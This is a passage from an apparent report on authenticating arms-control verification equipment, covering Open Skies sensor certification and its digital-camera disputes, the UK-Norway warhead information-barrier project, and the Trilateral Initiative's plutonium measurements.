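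The visitors had up to three eight-hour periods to examine the aircraft on the ground. The owner had to give them access to the whole aircraft, remove panels that hid a sensor or its associated equipment, and show them each sensor working. The owner also gave them its test data on how resolution changed with height. The visitors could take measurements and keep their notes private. But they could not "alter the electrical or mechanical structure" of the aircraft or its sensors, and they needed the owner's consent to use any instrument other than video cameras, audio recorders and hand-held computers. A host examining a duplicate recorder under the 1990 protocol had much greater freedom.

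The aircraft then flew over a calibration target in clear weather and daylight. For optical cameras, the target was a set of black and white bars on the ground, grouped by width. The owner supplied the target, and the visitors could check its dimensions. They also watched the sensor operators during the flight and the processing of the film afterwards. Everyone then examined the negative to find the narrowest bar they could still distinguish as separate. The width of that bar was the camera's ground resolution from the height flown.

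A camera records finer detail from lower down, so the participants could turn the result into a minimum height. In simplified form, the calculation is:

H_min = H_test × 30 / r

H_test is the height of the test flight, and r is the width in centimetres of the narrowest bar the camera could distinguish. If a camera flown at 2,000 metres could distinguish bars 25 centimetres wide, it had to stay above 2,400 metres on real missions.

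The full method included a correction for contrast. The target's white bars had to be at least five times as bright as its black ones, but the annexes required the calculation to assume a contrast ratio between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1. A contrast ratio C corresponds to a modulation of (C − 1)/(C + 1), so the target's modulation was about 0.66, while the calculation used a value between 0.23 and 0.6. Fine detail is harder to make out at low contrast, so the correction let aircraft fly somewhat lower than the simple height formula suggests. From that height, the camera could separate strongly contrasting objects slightly less than 30 centimetres apart, so the agreed limit depended partly on how resolution was measured.

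The approved heights varied a good deal with the lenses. For cameras meant for use below low cloud, Spitzer gives minimum heights from 1,130 metres on Russian aircraft to 2,150 metres on American ones.

The states therefore approved each camera for use only at or above a set height. If the pilot flew lower, the same camera would capture more detail than the limit allowed, and certification relied on people to prevent this. The host's monitors rode in the aircraft, where they could watch the flight instruments, and the host could forbid the use of any sensor below its approved height.

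After the flight, the owner and the visitors wrote a joint report recording the type of aircraft, its sensors and the minimum height for each. If any of them disagreed with the report, the aircraft could not make observation flights until they had resolved the disagreement. Members that had not attended had no right to reject the conclusions. One approval covered every aircraft of the same type that carried an identical set of sensors.

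The members had ten years to practice these procedures before the treaty took effect in January 2002. Dunay and colleagues count nearly 400 test flights in that time, and Germany hosted trial certifications of five foreign aircraft in 2000 and five more in 2001. Once the treaty was in force, the aircraft and sensors of 16 states passed the official certification.

### Checks before each flight

An aircraft that arrived for a mission might not be the one the experts had examined, or its owner might have modified it since. The host could therefore inspect it before every flight. The host had eight hours and up to ten inspectors to look for differences from the certified design and for equipment the treaty did not allow. The treaty banned devices for collecting radio and other electronic signals, except those the sensors and the aircraft itself needed.

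For this search, the annexes allowed X-ray and ultrasonic imaging, a borescope (a camera on a thin probe) and a logic analyser, which displays the signals passing between electronic components. The host could also ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over its own calibration target. If the camera captured too much detail, the host could propose raising the minimum flying height or prohibit the mission.

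Covers on the sensor openings stopped the crew from taking pictures on the way to and from the agreed route. Only someone outside the aircraft could remove or operate them, and both parties checked them on arrival and departure. During the mission the crew could not transmit any images. Afterwards both parties watched as the film or tape was sealed in containers.

### The taxi option

The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft, which Dunay and colleagues call the taxi option. The host then no longer had to fear a hidden antenna, but the monitoring party had to photograph the host's territory with the host's cameras. As at Mayak, the worry was false readings, since the host could supply a camera that took poor pictures, perhaps only over certain sites.

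| | Monitoring party brings the aircraft | Host supplies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects before the flight | The host, with up to ten people | The monitoring party, with up to five people |
| What they inspect | The whole aircraft and its sensors | The sensors and associated equipment |
| Instruments allowed | X-ray, ultrasound, borescope, logic analyser and others | Video cameras, audio recorders and hand-held computers, plus anything the host approves |
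| Required performance | No better than the treaty's limits | As good as the limits allow |
| Who picks first if there are two original sets of images | The host | The monitoring party |

The treaty first protected the monitoring party by setting the performance that a host's cameras had to reach. When the host supplied the aircraft, its optical cameras had to achieve a resolution of 30 centimetres, which was also the finest resolution allowed when the monitoring party brought its own aircraft. The monitoring party could demand a demonstration flight to check the host's camera. If the camera fell short, the monitoring party could propose flying lower to recover the detail, wait for a repair, or cancel the mission. Cancelling didn't count against its quota, but it went without the pictures it had come for that week.

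The monitoring party's staff stayed on board throughout. They could direct the sensor operators or, with advance notice, operate the sensors themselves, in which case the host was not responsible for any poor images.

If the host developed the film, up to two foreign officials could monitor every step with thermometers, chemical test kits and instruments for measuring the film's density. Before developing the real film, the parties processed a test strip with 21 known shades of grey. If the shades came out wrong, processing normally had to wait until the equipment and chemicals met their specifications. The test would catch a host that had weakened the developer to spoil the pictures.

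The monitoring party always had a right to an original. If there was only one negative, the monitoring party could keep it and the host received a copy. Every other member could request copies of images from any flight. Since several governments might hold the same photograph, none could easily pass off an altered version as genuine. Spitzer regards this authenticity as the main advantage of Open Skies over commercial satellites, whose operators process their images alone and do not disclose their methods. He had advised the German Foreign Ministry on the treaty and attended meetings of its sensor experts, so this is an insider's judgement, but he reports that satellite companies agreed.

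These protections were strongest once the parties were in the air. The inspection normally had to end at least four hours before take-off, and the inspection rules don't require anyone to guard the aircraft during those hours. The host could therefore be the last to have access to the aircraft on its own airfield, which would give it the advantage under the Los Alamos test of "Who gets it last?"

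### From film to digital

Most of these checks were designed for film cameras. A commercial digital camera for large-scale aerial mapping appeared in 2000, and manufacturers and users soon began to abandon film. The United States was one of the strongest advocates of moving to digital cameras. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Rose Gottemoeller, then an assistant secretary of state, told the treaty's 2010 review conference that film cameras were "no longer adequate". A working group of the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the body in Vienna where all members meet, had been preparing rules for digital cameras since 2006. The Commission eventually admitted them under the existing category of video cameras, so that no parliament had to ratify an amendment.

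Digital cameras made the resolution easier to predict. The width of ground that one pixel covers is:

ground width = height × pixel size / focal length

The camera that Germany bought for its new Open Skies aircraft has pixels 4.6 micrometres wide. With its longest lens, 90 millimetres, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground from 5,870 metres, the height Germany planned for its high-altitude pictures. The treaty's declarations for video cameras include the pixel size and focal length, so other states could calculate the ground covered by each pixel before any flight.

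The images were harder to control after the flight. Two people can watch a negative being developed, but a computer can copy or change a digital file without any visible sign. The members therefore agreed on processing steps. Inspectors sealed the storage devices at the end of the mission. The operators then converted the raw data into an agreed image format, copied the images, checked the copies, erased the raw data and checked the erasure, all with experts from both sides present. The system's owner had to document the software for all members.

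Digital images also carried more information at the same resolution. The treaty's film was black and white, while the new cameras could record colour and near-infrared light. Near-infrared images can reveal camouflage made from cut branches because dying leaves reflect that light differently from living ones. The certification test measured resolution by the number of bars visible in an image, so it did not account for this extra information.

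The best-known objection was about what analysts might do with the images later. On 2 March 2016, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a congressional hearing that the amount of data and "the things you can do with post-processing" would give Russia a significant advantage. Defense News' *Pentagon official decries Russian flights over US* (2016) reported that he mentioned ports, bases and critical infrastructure. The State Department defended the treaty. Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, had answered a similar question a week earlier, and Inside Defense described him as "unflappable".

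Stewart's criticism of the test had some merit. Software can sharpen a blurred image, and by combining overlapping frames it can sometimes recover detail smaller than a pixel. Specialists knew this long before 2016. An appendix on verifying the resolution limit in Dunay and colleagues' 2004 book includes examples of sub-pixel resolution and deblurring filters. Certification set the quality of the image that both parties received. The treaty required each government to use the data only for the treaty's purposes, but did not limit how extensively its analysts could process them afterward.

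However, an analyst could already scan a film negative and process the scan, so digital cameras made an old loophole more convenient. The United States and its allies could process their own pictures of Russia in the same way. Erasing the raw data also reduced the problem, because each party took home only the agreed images.

### What a test flight could miss

A test over painted bars measures how well a camera performs that day, in the mode it is running. A dishonest builder could fit a chip with smaller pixels than it had declared and program the software to merge them during certification. The test would then show the expected resolution of 30 centimetres. On a real mission, the software could save the unmerged data to a hidden memory. Test flights would be no better at finding this hidden switch than functional tests are at finding one in a radiation detector.

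Such a trick was harder with film cameras, because a lens and film of known quality can record only so much detail from a given height, and no program can change that in flight. With digital cameras, the host had to rely more on its physical search. Inspectors might recognise the wrong chip, find the extra memory on an X-ray or notice unexpected signals with the logic analyser, but they had only eight hours to search an aircraft that might be as large as an airliner. Under these rules, they had a fair chance of finding a crude addition but a much poorer chance of finding altered software in a component that belonged there.

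Under the taxi option, in which the host supplied the aircraft and camera, the monitoring party had even less chance of finding tampering, because its inspectors could not bring an X-ray machine or logic analyser without the host's consent. If the host had programmed its camera to lose focus slightly near one missile base, a demonstration flight beside the airfield would have shown nothing wrong. The monitoring party would have had to notice the fault in the pictures, and it might have mistaken the blur for haze or vibration. The United States could have compared the pictures with its own satellite images, but many smaller members had no such satellites.

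States could accept these gaps because a state that secretly obtained somewhat sharper pictures would have learned little that it could not find out in other ways. Spitzer notes that the best commercial satellites had come to offer about the same resolution as Open Skies cameras. A state caught cheating would also have lost its access to the other side's territory.

### The American vetoes

Russia was the first member to submit a digital camera. The system, OSDCAM 4060, consists of 40 small cameras, and the Moscow company KSI assembled it from consumer chips and lenses. Russia presented it in 2013, but the United States withheld its signature for eight months. According to Spitzer, some American agencies were suspicious of how much the camera could collect, but they lost the dispute to officials who argued that 30-centimetre resolution means the same on a digital camera as on film.

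On 2 June 2014, TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* quoted a State Department source as saying that the United States had certified the camera system for the An-30B, a medium-range propeller aircraft, despite Pentagon opposition. The system made its first treaty flight the following month.

The An-30B was for flights over Europe. In February 2016 Russia asked to use a digital camera on the Tu-154, a jet that could carry it over the United States. This was the request that alarmed Stewart. Russia submitted the technical data on 22 February, starting a review of at least 120 days. The State Department said its team would include legal and policy experts as well as technical ones. The members approved the Tu-154 later that year.

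The sharpest dispute was over a third aircraft, the Tu-214ON, which carried the same camera. From 2 to 11 September 2018, 72 experts from 23 states examined it at the Kubinka airfield near Moscow. They met the builders of the aircraft and the developers of its cameras, and the test flights took place on 6 and 7 September, according to UAWire's *US disallows Russia to use new Tu-214 for Open Skies observation flights*, which relays an interview in the Russian defence ministry's newspaper. On the last day, 22 delegations signed the report and the American delegation refused. TASS reported that Sergei Ryzhkov, the Russian official responsible, complained that the head of the American delegation gave no reasons and cited "direct instructions from Washington".

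A week later Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. She did not say what the government and the experts had discussed or why they had not discussed it earlier. The United States signed on 24 September. A State Department official said the review had confirmed that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements (quoted in Reif 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*).

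Thompson's explanation may be accurate, since an expert in Washington might well have had a question that the delegation at Kubinka could not answer. But the members had already approved the camera on two other aircraft, and American officials never publicly named a defect or accused Russia of hiding a covert function in it. The objections that became public in 2014 and 2016 were about how much the camera would reveal when working as declared. The Soviets had objected to CargoScan for the same reason.

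A unanimity rule reassures each state that the others cannot force it to accept equipment it distrusts. But it also lets a state delay approval for unrelated reasons, and the treaty gave Russia no way to overrule the refusal in 2018. Russia had little need to, because it could keep flying aircraft that the members had already certified while it waited. A veto over firmware updates could do more harm, because chips would keep running the faulty code that the update was meant to fix.

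Requiring unanimity caused longer stoppages elsewhere in the treaty. The Consultative Commission also decides by consensus, and a dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join blocked its work from January 2011 to July 2012. Georgia's refusal to accept Russian flights led to a deadlock that stopped all treaty flights in 2018, the year the Tu-214ON was approved.

### The withdrawals

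The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on 22 November. According to Janes, the United States cited repeated Russian violations, such as refusing flights within 10 kilometres of the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. It had also accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Despite its early enthusiasm for digital sensors, the United States left before its own digital system was ready. It had awarded the contract for the system in 2016, but problems in testing had delayed certification until at least the autumn of 2020.

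After that, Russia's main concern was that NATO members would pass their copies of photographs of Russia to the United States, which no longer had to accept Russian flights in return. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how Russia demanded binding written promises that they would not share the photographs and would allow flights over American bases on their territory. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum in December 2020 but offered to keep talking. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021. The right to copies had helped to make the images trustworthy, but it only worked if every state that might see them stayed in the treaty.

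Almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over one another. At the end of 2021 the remaining members could not agree on flight quotas for 2022. Only eight of them had certified aircraft with sensors, and one of those, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* still lists 32 members, whose representatives meet monthly in Vienna.

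## How the UK and Norway designed a detector together

Inspectors cannot take home gamma-ray measurements of a nuclear warhead, as the monitoring party could with photographs under Open Skies, because the measurements can reveal the warhead's materials and something of its design. In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing a detector that would measure a warhead's radiation and show the inspectors only a coloured light. They worked out every part of the design together, whereas the American–Russian plan for Mayak left the host to build the equipment.

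The work was part of the UK-Norway Initiative, which also ran practice inspections. The British participants came from the Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. Four Norwegian research institutes took part, and VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, sent observers. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2010), the partners' working paper, calls this the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had tried to collaborate in this field.

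Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bars it from receiving warhead design information. Article I forbids nuclear powers to help other states get nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids those states to accept such help. Britain therefore could not have shown Norwegian inspectors the raw measurements of a warhead even if it had wanted to. Russia, by contrast, chose to keep the composition of its plutonium secret at Mayak, where it was dealing with a country that already had warheads.

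The NPT also restricted what the engineers could say to each other. A second working paper, also called *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), states that the partners never discussed or used information that might help anyone acquire a weapon. The Norwegians had to help design an instrument for measuring warheads without knowing what readings a warhead would produce.

### From a spectrum to a coloured light

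The device has two parts, a germanium detector and an electronic unit. The detector produces an electrical pulse for each gamma ray it absorbs, and the pulse's size depends on the ray's energy. Counting the pulses at each energy gives a spectrum, a graph on which every radioactive isotope has peaks at its own energies. Cobalt-60 has two strong peaks that are far apart and easy to recognise. Plutonium has many peaks, and their relative sizes show how much of each isotope is present.

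The electronic unit collects the spectrum, and its software compares it with criteria both parties have agreed on. A green light means the declared material is in the container, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the data. The rest of the information barrier consists of procedures, such as searching the inspectors for recording devices.

The first version detected cobalt-60, which has nothing to do with weapons. According to the UK government, this let the participants discuss every technical problem freely. The later version measures plutonium and tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. Weapon designers want little plutonium-240, which builds up while fuel is in a reactor. Plutonium usually counts as weapons-grade if it contains no more than about 7 per cent plutonium-240, or a ratio of about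 13 to 1.

In general, an analyst can calculate the ratio from one peak of each isotope:

N₂₃₉ / N₂₄₀ = (A₂₃₉ / A₂₄₀) × (T₂₃₉ / T₂₄₀) × (b₂₄₀ ε₂₄₀) / (b₂₃₉ ε₂₃₉)

N is the number of atoms, A is the area of the peak, T is the half-life, and b is the share of decays that produce a gamma ray of that energy. Published tables give T and b. ε is the chance that the detector registers such a ray. It depends on the distance and on the walls of the container, which the inspectors may know nothing about. But if the two isotopes' peaks are close in energy, the walls weaken both about equally and ε almost cancels out. Plutonium-239 has a peak at 645.9 kiloelectronvolts, and plutonium-240 has one at 642.5.

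A ratio is more practical to check than a mass, because shielding reduces the count and makes a large piece of plutonium look smaller. But neighbouring peaks in the spectrum overlap, so the software has to fit curves to separate them. A fitting mistake changes the ratio, and the inspectors would see only its effect on the indicator light.

### One design, two builders

The partners built two prototypes of the cobalt version from the joint design, one at AWE and one in Norway. According to *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), slides by a Norwegian participant, the device was meant to be as simple as possible, modular, robust, portable, battery-powered, and made of cheap commercial components. Most of these features also make a device easier to check. A simple circuit leaves fewer places to hide an extra part, and either party can buy commercial components for comparison, as with the Open Skies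 sensors.

The modular construction let the inspectors check the particular device in front of them. Before a measurement, they could ask the host to replace any module with a spare and then examine the module for alterations. After the measurement, they could examine all the modules again except the data processing module, because it had handled the secret spectrum.

That exception is serious for the monitoring party, because a host that wanted a false green light would have most reason to tamper with the data processing module, the only module that inspectors cannot open afterwards. At nuclear test sites, the 1990 protocol let the host take apart the recorder that had made the measurement. Warhead inspectors instead have to rely on the swap beforehand and on watching the device from then on.

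Commercial parts also have a drawback. Britain and Norway designed the circuit, but it used chips designed by other companies. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides by engineers from AWE and the American weapons laboratory Sandia, identifies the processor as probably the hardest component to verify because it is the most complex. The slides compare types of processor partly by how much they can do beyond what the task needs. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) states that nobody can yet inspect modern digital chips completely, because their features are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, so its design keeps the secret part of the measurement in analog circuits.

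Joint design does little to show what a purchased chip contains. Helguero and Hammon at Sandia explore a different division of labour in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, with the hardware and firmware supplied separately.

### Tests on plutonium

The plutonium version was nearly complete by 2011. In autumn 2012 the team took it to Dounreay, a nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland, and measured plutonium samples with a range of isotopic ratios, each weighing hundreds of grams. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, were present. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised reference samples.

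According to the UK-Norway Initiative's 2015 paper, the team used the results to estimate how often the device would wrongly show green or wrongly show red in a laboratory. The paper does not give either rate. It places more emphasis on a problem that laboratory tests cannot settle, which is how to interpret the light when nobody in the room knows the item's true ratio.

The difficulty comes from random error near the threshold. An item whose ratio is far above the threshold passes almost every time, but one exactly at the threshold passes only about half the time. In a laboratory the team knows which kind of sample it is measuring, but an inspector who sees a red light cannot tell a fake from a genuine item whose ratio is close to the threshold. Repeating the measurement would help, but the proportion of green lights would also show roughly how far the item's ratio was from the threshold,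 which the host may want to keep secret.

The initiative published the algorithm, so others could look for faults in it. Reistad, Syed and colleagues reanalysed gamma-ray data from the device's development in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019). Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined how other radioactive sources could spoil the result.

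Two years later, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues applied the algorithm to spent reactor fuel, a much messier source than a piece of plutonium (*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, 2021). The ratios agreed well with those from PC-FRAM, an established analysis program, though other radioactive materials in the fuel caused some discrepancies.

Reistad had worked on the initiative. A joint team can easily miss faults like these. Both parties had approved the method, and neither had hidden anything in it. An honest error in an agreed algorithm would appear in every copy of the device, so comparing copies would never expose it. These faults were found because the method was open and the researchers had real data to test it on.

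### The same program in two languages

The team wrote two versions of the plutonium software to find out whether one would be easier to authenticate. Both carry out the same mathematical analysis. One is in Ada, a high-level language that a trained reader can follow fairly easily. The other is in assembly code, in which each line usually corresponds to a single processor instruction.

An inspector can see what the program is supposed to do more quickly from the Ada version than from the assembly version. But a compiler has to translate Ada into binary code before the processor can run it. Compilers are large and complicated, and a faulty or rigged one could add something that nobody would find in the Ada text. The assembler used for assembly code does a much simpler translation, so an inspector can compare the binary code with the source almost line by line. However, the assembly source is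 long and its purpose is hard to follow, which gives a builder more room to disguise a hidden switch as ordinary arithmetic.

The 2015 paper describes the comparison as ongoing and does not report which version was easier to authenticate. The project is therefore evidence that the choice between versions matters to people who have to authenticate equipment, but it does not establish which version is better.

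Formal methods, which are techniques for proving that a program meets a precise specification on every possible input, offer some help with either language. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes one way to use them on the initiative's software. In principle, they can catch a hidden switch triggered by an input that no tester would think to try. But the proof is only as good as the specification, and it applies to the code that somebody analysed, which may differ from the code in the device.

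Brotz and colleagues, who include Evans, set out what an inspecting party would have to establish to close these gaps:

- The hardware and software designs do what the parties agreed and nothing else.
- No step between the design and the finished product has added a function.
- The finished device is equivalent to the design that the inspectors verified.
- Nothing alters the device while it is in operation.

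Reading the source code addresses only the first of these, and only for software. *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (2024), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, still described a gap nine years after Evans's paper in verifying that the code in an arms-control device does its job, "no more and no less", every time. The project behind it was looking for formal tools that inspectors could use.

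### Torland and Luvania

For the practice inspections, the partners invented two countries. Torland had nuclear weapons and had declared it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs. Luvania had no nuclear weapons, and Torland invited Luvanian inspectors to follow one bomb through the process. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, reversing their real roles. This made each team deal with the other's usual problems and reduced the risk of a leak, since the British had no facility of their own to protect. The bomb was a mock-up containing cobalt-60.

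The inspectors first visited Torland's "atomic weapons laboratory", a set of mock facilities in Norway, in December 2008 to negotiate what they would be allowed to do. They returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days. Torland supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements. Photographs in Mykkeltveit (2012), *Research into Nuclear Disarmament*, show an inspector standing by while a host representative measures the closed transport container with the information barrier. The inspectors could not watch the host remove the bomb from the container.

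The inspectors had more influence over the seals that protected containers and rooms between visits. Shortly before a host-supplied seal went into use, they coated it with adhesive containing glitter, which set in a random pattern. They photographed the pattern and later checked it against a new photograph by flicking between the two images on their own computer. The host would have had to copy the position of every speck to swap the seal unnoticed. The method worked well, except that some seals peeled off the painted walls.

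This is an easy way to deal with equipment from a suspect supplier, because the inspectors only had to know that the seal was still the same one, not how it had been made. The method would not have worked for the information barrier, because a mark on the outside of a detector does not reveal a switch built into it from the start.

The information barrier gave the expected green light all four times the host's staff used it. The inspectors concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had moved through the declared process. But the players did not authenticate the host's equipment during the exercise. They assumed both countries had already done so.

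The inspectors also could not establish that the object was an Odin bomb, which the participants call the initialisation problem. Seals and cameras can show that the item at the end is the same one as at the start, and a green light can show that it contains the right material, but a host could start with a decoy that contains that material too. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's 2010 paper, none of the measures ruled this out. Documents on the bomb's history helped a little, but they were written by Torland, the host under inspection.

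### A host that put security first

The partners felt that security had been too lax in the Norway exercise. For the next one, in December 2010, they moved to a low-security part of an AWE site, and each country played its real role, Britain as nuclear-armed Torland and Norway as non-nuclear Luvania. The planners told the host team to put security first, to act as if it had little experience of inspections, and to respond to requests without volunteering help.

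*The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012), the partners' report on the exercise, describes a tense first day of negotiation. Torland refused to provide maps of the site or to let anyone take satellite position readings. For safety reasons it limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, which also made the visitors easier to control. The next day the inspectors discovered that the 75 minutes included changing into protective clothing. They had thought "the facility" meant the room with the container, but the host had meant the whole building.

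Torland also insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, so that Luvania could not take covert measurements. The inspectors accepted this for the seals on two conditions. They would choose some of the seals at random to take away, and they would check the others after the host had applied them. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Torland presented a selection of seals of a jointly agreed type. None of them had yet been in the high-security area.
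2. The inspectors picked two sets at random.
3. They took the first set off the site for destructive analysis.
4. The second set went into a clear plastic bag, which the host carried and the inspectors kept in sight.
5. Inside the facility, the host's staff applied these seals to the container and photographed them. One inspector then came forward to check them by hand.

The choice went smoothly and, according to the report, gave both parties some confidence in the equipment. The fourth step failed, with both sides at times losing sight of the bag between the selection and the application. The host's escorts also struggled to supervise the visitors and the sealing at once, and the participants called the process "awkward".

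A lapse of that kind undoes much of the benefit of the destructive analysis. Even if the first set was perfect, the seals on the container could be substitutes that the host had swapped in on the way. The negotiators of the 1990 test protocol addressed the same danger by putting both parties' seals on the shipping containers. Here the seals themselves were in transit, and the two parties relied on people watching them over a short walk. Both parties had every reason to make the exercise work, but they still failed to keep the seals under watch.

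The inspectors had more difficulty with detectors. They wanted to plan where and how to use an information barrier in a future inspection, but Torland would not describe the container's construction, which it regarded as part of the weapon's protection. It also withheld information about the room. The inspectors began to ask whether Torland could "spoof" the measurement, for example with something hidden in the surroundings, and they never found a suitable plan for inspections.

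This doubt would remain even if both parties had designed, built and examined the detector. The detector could correctly report the radiation reaching it, but the host could still arrange for some of that radiation to come from something other than the item being inspected. Work on background radiation by Reistad and colleagues suggests that the inspectors were right to worry. They needed to know about the building as well as the device, but the host's security rules kept them from learning about the building.

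The inspectors did complete their visit, but they had little confidence in what they had learned from it.

### Trust and confidence

The contrast between the exercises led the partners to ask what the inspectors' "confidence" had consisted of. King's College London joined them to study the question, and distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a positive expectation about somebody else's motives and intentions.

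A state can deeply distrust a rival and still be quite confident of catching any violation, or trust a neighbour completely and have no way to detect a broken promise. The 2015 paper concludes that a warhead verification system must produce high confidence "regardless of the level of trust between the parties". It also warns that inspectors who become familiar with their hosts may mistake the trust they have built for confidence in the process.

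The initiative's exercises look like an example of this. In 2009 the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment, and they listed Torland's "exemplary" cooperation among the grounds for their high confidence. In 2010 the inspectors at least took a random sample of the seals for destructive analysis, yet their confidence was low. The exercises differed in other ways, and the 2010 inspectors received much less information about the site. Still, part of the difference in confidence probably came from the host's manner, which a state intending to cheat could easily imitate.

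Student exercises in Norway, which began in 2013, were meant to study this more carefully by varying the technical information and the human relations. The organisers collected questionnaires, interviews and feedback during play. By 2015 they had held six exercises, with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Høibråten's slides describe an information barrier as "only as good as the level of trust placed in it". In King's College's terminology, the word should be "confidence". The slip is easy to make because inspectors who can see only a coloured light have very little evidence and must rely mostly on their opinion of the device's builders and operators.

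### Allies and rivals

The 2015 paper stresses that the device is "a research tool" for learning how two parties can build and maintain joint confidence in equipment, and that several factors would make operational use challenging. No inspector has used it to check a real warhead under a treaty.

Britain and Norway are also allies, both founding members of NATO in 1949. Norway had no need to fear that AWE would rig a detector to deceive it, and Britain had little reason to suspect Norwegian engineers of hiding a transmitter in one. Neither team tried to build a rigged version to test whether the other would notice. The project showed that engineers can agree on a specification, a circuit and an algorithm even when one side withholds the most relevant secrets, which was not obvious beforehand. It did not show that their methods would catch a cheating partner.

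The arrangement was also one-sided, since Norway has no warheads for Britain to inspect. MacArthur and colleagues counted on the expectation of a return visit to restrain a host, but a real version of this arrangement would lack that expectation.

Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) report in *Trusted Processor* that a Russian weapons laboratory evaluated a processor from Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, for use in information barriers and was developing its own processor.

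In the mid-1990s, American weapons laboratories also began technical exchanges with Chinese nuclear institutes, including the academy that designs China's warheads. These exchanges are the closer precedent for AI chips because the United States and China are the two states that would have to agree. They discussed how to verify arms-control agreements and how to guard and track nuclear material. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking the material at an institute near Beijing. This was much less ambitious than jointly designing a warhead detector, because the equipment protected the host's own material and did not have to reassure a suspicious foreign inspector.

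The exchanges ended soon afterwards. A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox had been investigating how China acquired American technology. Its public report, released in May 1999, accused China of stealing design information on American nuclear warheads, which China denied. That same month, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China suspended official arms-control talks with the United States.

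The collapse came because, in the political climate of 1999, meetings between the two countries' weapons scientists looked like a danger to American secrets. The equipment had little to do with it. Joint design is especially vulnerable to this suspicion because the engineers must meet repeatedly over years. The British and Norwegian teams took about five years from their first meetings to plutonium measurements at Dounreay, with no political crisis between their governments. The rules for CORRTEX and Open Skies required less contact, since one party could build its equipment at home and present it for inspection.

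Later work on joint equipment has brought in more countries, though mostly friendly ones. In December 2011 the initiative held a workshop in London for 12 states without nuclear weapons and the United States, and the delegates broadly agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technical development. Reistad reported in *Disarmament Verification* in 2016 that Britain and Norway were looking into a small multilateral collaboration. The two countries later worked with Sweden and the United States, and in 2017 all four practised a warhead inspection at a Royal Air Force base in England.

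## Building instruments so that both sides can examine them

Britain and Norway shared the drawings of their detector, and neither expected the other to cheat. In the same decade, a Russian weapons laboratory built a detector to measure Russian plutonium, and foreign inspectors were supposed to rely on its red and green lights. Authentication is hardest in a case like this, because the party with the most to gain from a false reading builds the instrument, and no one else can see the data because it would reveal that party's secrets.

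### The Trilateral Initiative

The detector came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the IAEA launched in Vienna on 17 September 1996 to let the IAEA verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023) names the Russian signatory as Viktor Mikhailov, by then minister of atomic energy. Mikhailov had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada in 1988.

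The IAEA already monitored some American weapons material, 10 tons of highly enriched uranium and two tons of plutonium submitted in 1993, but the United States could withdraw it at will. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout its six years, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the new system was meant to be irreversible and to cover material still in classified form, such as the plutonium core of a bomb. The parties took Article I of the NPT to bar them from revealing weapons information to the IAEA, just as it barred Britain from revealing it to Norway.

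The working group decided to accept classified objects without trying to prove that they had come from warheads. This avoided the initialisation problem that later defeated the inspectors of the imaginary Odin bomb. The experts then looked for a measurement that could not extract a secret even if inspectors saw all the data. They found none, so they chose an information barrier that would answer three questions about each container:

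- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

To estimate the mass, the detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, and the rate of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. The gamma-ray spectrum shows what fraction of the plutonium is plutonium-240. In simplified form:

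total plutonium mass = mass of plutonium-240 / fraction that is plutonium-240

If the neutron counter measures 231 grams of plutonium-240 and that isotope makes up 6.6 per cent of the plutonium, the container holds 3.5 kilograms of plutonium. The calculation combines two secret numbers, so the device has to hold both in memory briefly.

The group discussed two ways of authenticating the equipment. The IAEA could build it, but the two states might then need 18 months to review it. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the IAEA would take a sample away to examine and seal the rest. The group preferred the second plan but did not work it out in detail.

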